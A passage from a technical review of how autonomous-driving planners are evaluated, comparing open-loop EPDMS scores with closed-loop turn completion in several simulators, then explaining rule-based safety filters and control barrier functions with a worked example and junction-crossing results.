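EPDMS partly accounts for what happens after the first plan. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which renders synthetic camera views before the test from positions the car might reach. The planner then plans again from each of these views. The scores of these second plans count for more when they start close to where the first plan ended, and their weighted average is multiplied by the first plan's score (*CLOVER*, 2026). But none of the views result from the planner's own plan, so its errors have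 little chance to build up.

Gao and colleagues measured what this can hide by testing planners on 269 turns in three simulators (HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey), which reconstruct real streets from recorded drives and render what the car would see. The table gives the percentage of turns completed by each planner that has an EPDMS, and by a replay of the human drivers.

| Planner | EPDMS | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
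|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| Gao and colleagues' planner | 88.7 | 76 | 56 | 47 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100 | 89 | 88 |

The planner with the highest EPDMS completed the fewest turns on AlpaSim but the most on HUGSIM. On NAVSIM's own turning scenes, the four planners from other teams planned successfully in 86 to 95 per cent of cases, judged by a stricter rule than the simulators used. Poor image quality in the simulators is unlikely to be the main reason for the failed turns, because garage, WA-JEPA, DrivoR and the team's own planner completed 87 to 91 per cent of equally long straight stretches on Odyssey.

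Results also differ between simulators, partly because developers tune planners for particular ones. Developers had trained five planners, or reported results for them, on one of the three simulators. These planners completed an average of 64 per cent of the turns on that simulator and 36 per cent on the other two. Gao and colleagues trained their planner in AlpaSim, so its 76 per cent there is a favourable figure. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, because there were only 57 turns on AlpaSim and 99 on HUGSIM.

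*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that open-loop scores become less informative on longer drives. It ran planners in one platform under both kinds of test, and the correlation between the scores fell sharply once the simulated drive lasted longer than the plan. Part of the gap came from unfamiliar-looking images, and adapting the planners' image processing largely removed that part. The rest came from training the planners to produce a good complete plan, although in closed loop the car follows only the beginning of each plan before making a new one. Open-loop scores can also understate an improvement. *DriveMind* (2026) reports that a method for tracking uncertain beliefs about the scene raised PDMS only from 78.2 to 81.0, but helped much more on Bench2Drive.

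It is harder to say how well human ratings predict closed-loop driving, because only one of the four planners with a Rater Feedback Score from Waymo's test in Yang and colleagues' tables, AutoVLA, also has a Bench2Drive result. The scores rank the four planners in the same order as distance from the human path does, except for one swapped pair, perhaps because the score depends on how close a plan is to trajectories that people rated rather than on a rating of the plan itself. DriveCritic's comparisons are weak evidence of how well EPDMS predicts human preference, because they come from scenes chosen to expose EPDMS's faults.

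Road tests would settle some of this, but Yang and colleagues consider the published ones difficult to compare because they use different vehicles, sensors, routes and measures. Some papers report real-road driving, while others report only how fast the planner runs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends supporting any claim with at least one test on real recordings and one in a simulator where other vehicles react. Because planners have an advantage in the simulator used to train them, it would be sensible to add a test in a second simulator that the developers did not use for training.

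### Safety layers outside the reward

Even a carefully tested reward will have faults, so many systems check the policy's output before the car acts on it. The simplest check is a rule-based filter on the planned trajectory. It predicts where other road users will be and rejects any plan that would hit one, leave the road or leave too little room to brake, however high the plan's reward. The car then takes the next-best plan that passes, or a fallback such as a controlled stop if none does. DriveIRL's safety filter works this way.

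A *control barrier function* corrects individual steering and acceleration commands instead of rejecting whole plans. The designer chooses a function *h* that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. Suppose the car is driving towards a stationary obstacle, and *h* is the distance to the obstacle minus a safety margin. At speed *v* and acceleration *a*, *h* shrinks at rate *v*, and this rate changes by *a*. A common form of the safety condition is

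$$\ddot h + (\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)\,\dot h + \lambda_1\lambda_2\,h \ge 0, \quad\text{so}\quad a \le \lambda_1\lambda_2\,h - (\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)\,v$$

where the dots mean rates of change over time, and the designer chooses the positive constants λ₁ and λ₂. If the car starts with enough room and can always brake as hard as the condition requires, *h* never falls below zero.

With λ₁ at 1.5, λ₂ at 0.3 and a speed of 5 metres per second, the car may accelerate at up to 4.5 metres per second squared when *h* is 30 metres. At 20 metres it may not accelerate at all, and at 15 it must brake at 2.25 or more. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 when *h* is 15, the filter replaces it with the closest permitted command, braking at 2.25. This filter is very cautious, since steady braking at only 0.83 would stop the car within 15 metres.

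In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) show both the benefit and the drawback of such caution. They used a hand-written reward to train a policy to cross simulated junctions without traffic lights. Five networks estimate each action's return, with a focus on the worst quarter of outcomes. A barrier filter then corrects the action. The filter becomes more permissive when the uncertainty in the networks' estimates is low, and much stricter when it is in roughly the top 2.5 per cent. A violation is a collision or a broken traffic rule, and a frozen car is one that runs out of time because it makes too little progress.

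| Traffic | Version | Success | Violation | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No filter | 89.4% | 10.1% | 0.1% |
| Normal | Fixed filter | 9.2% | 4.6% | 86.2% |
| Normal | Adaptive filter | 92.3% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| Dense, left turn | No filter | 83.3% | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| Dense, left turn | Fixed filter | 8.5% | 3.4% | 88.1% |
| Dense, left turn | Adaptive filter | 86.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% |

The adaptive filter roughly halved violations and still let the car cross. The fixed filter made the policy almost useless, partly because it was active during training and left the policy with little experience of crossing. But in dense traffic, the fixed filter resulted in less than half as many violations as the adaptive one. The whole system took 22 milliseconds per decision on average and less than 60 at worst, which is fast enough for a car. Li and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

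Even with the adaptive filter, one crossing in 22 in normal traffic ended in a violation. The mathematical guarantee depends on conditions that often don't hold. The filter assumes that other vehicles keep their speed and direction, and sometimes no available combination of braking and steering satisfies the filter's safety condition. Making the filter more permissive also gives up the strict guarantee, because it lets *h* drop slightly below zero. The adaptive filter isn't fully independent of the reward either, because the networks that adjust it learned from that reward. If all five networks confidently overrate a dangerous action, the filter relaxes when the car needs it. A fixed filter avoids this problem but may leave the car stuck at the junction.

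A layer of this kind can't protect a cyclist whom the sensors have missed, or catch bad driving that its rules don't cover, such as missing an exit, frightening a passenger or confusing the driver behind. In Gao and colleagues' HUGSIM tests, WA-JEPA and DrivoR failed most often by not taking the turn, which a collision check would not catch. Even when a layer works, it can hide a faulty reward. A policy that keeps planning to drive too close looks safe while the filter corrects it, so developers should record how often the filter intervenes and repeat the simulator tests with it switched off.
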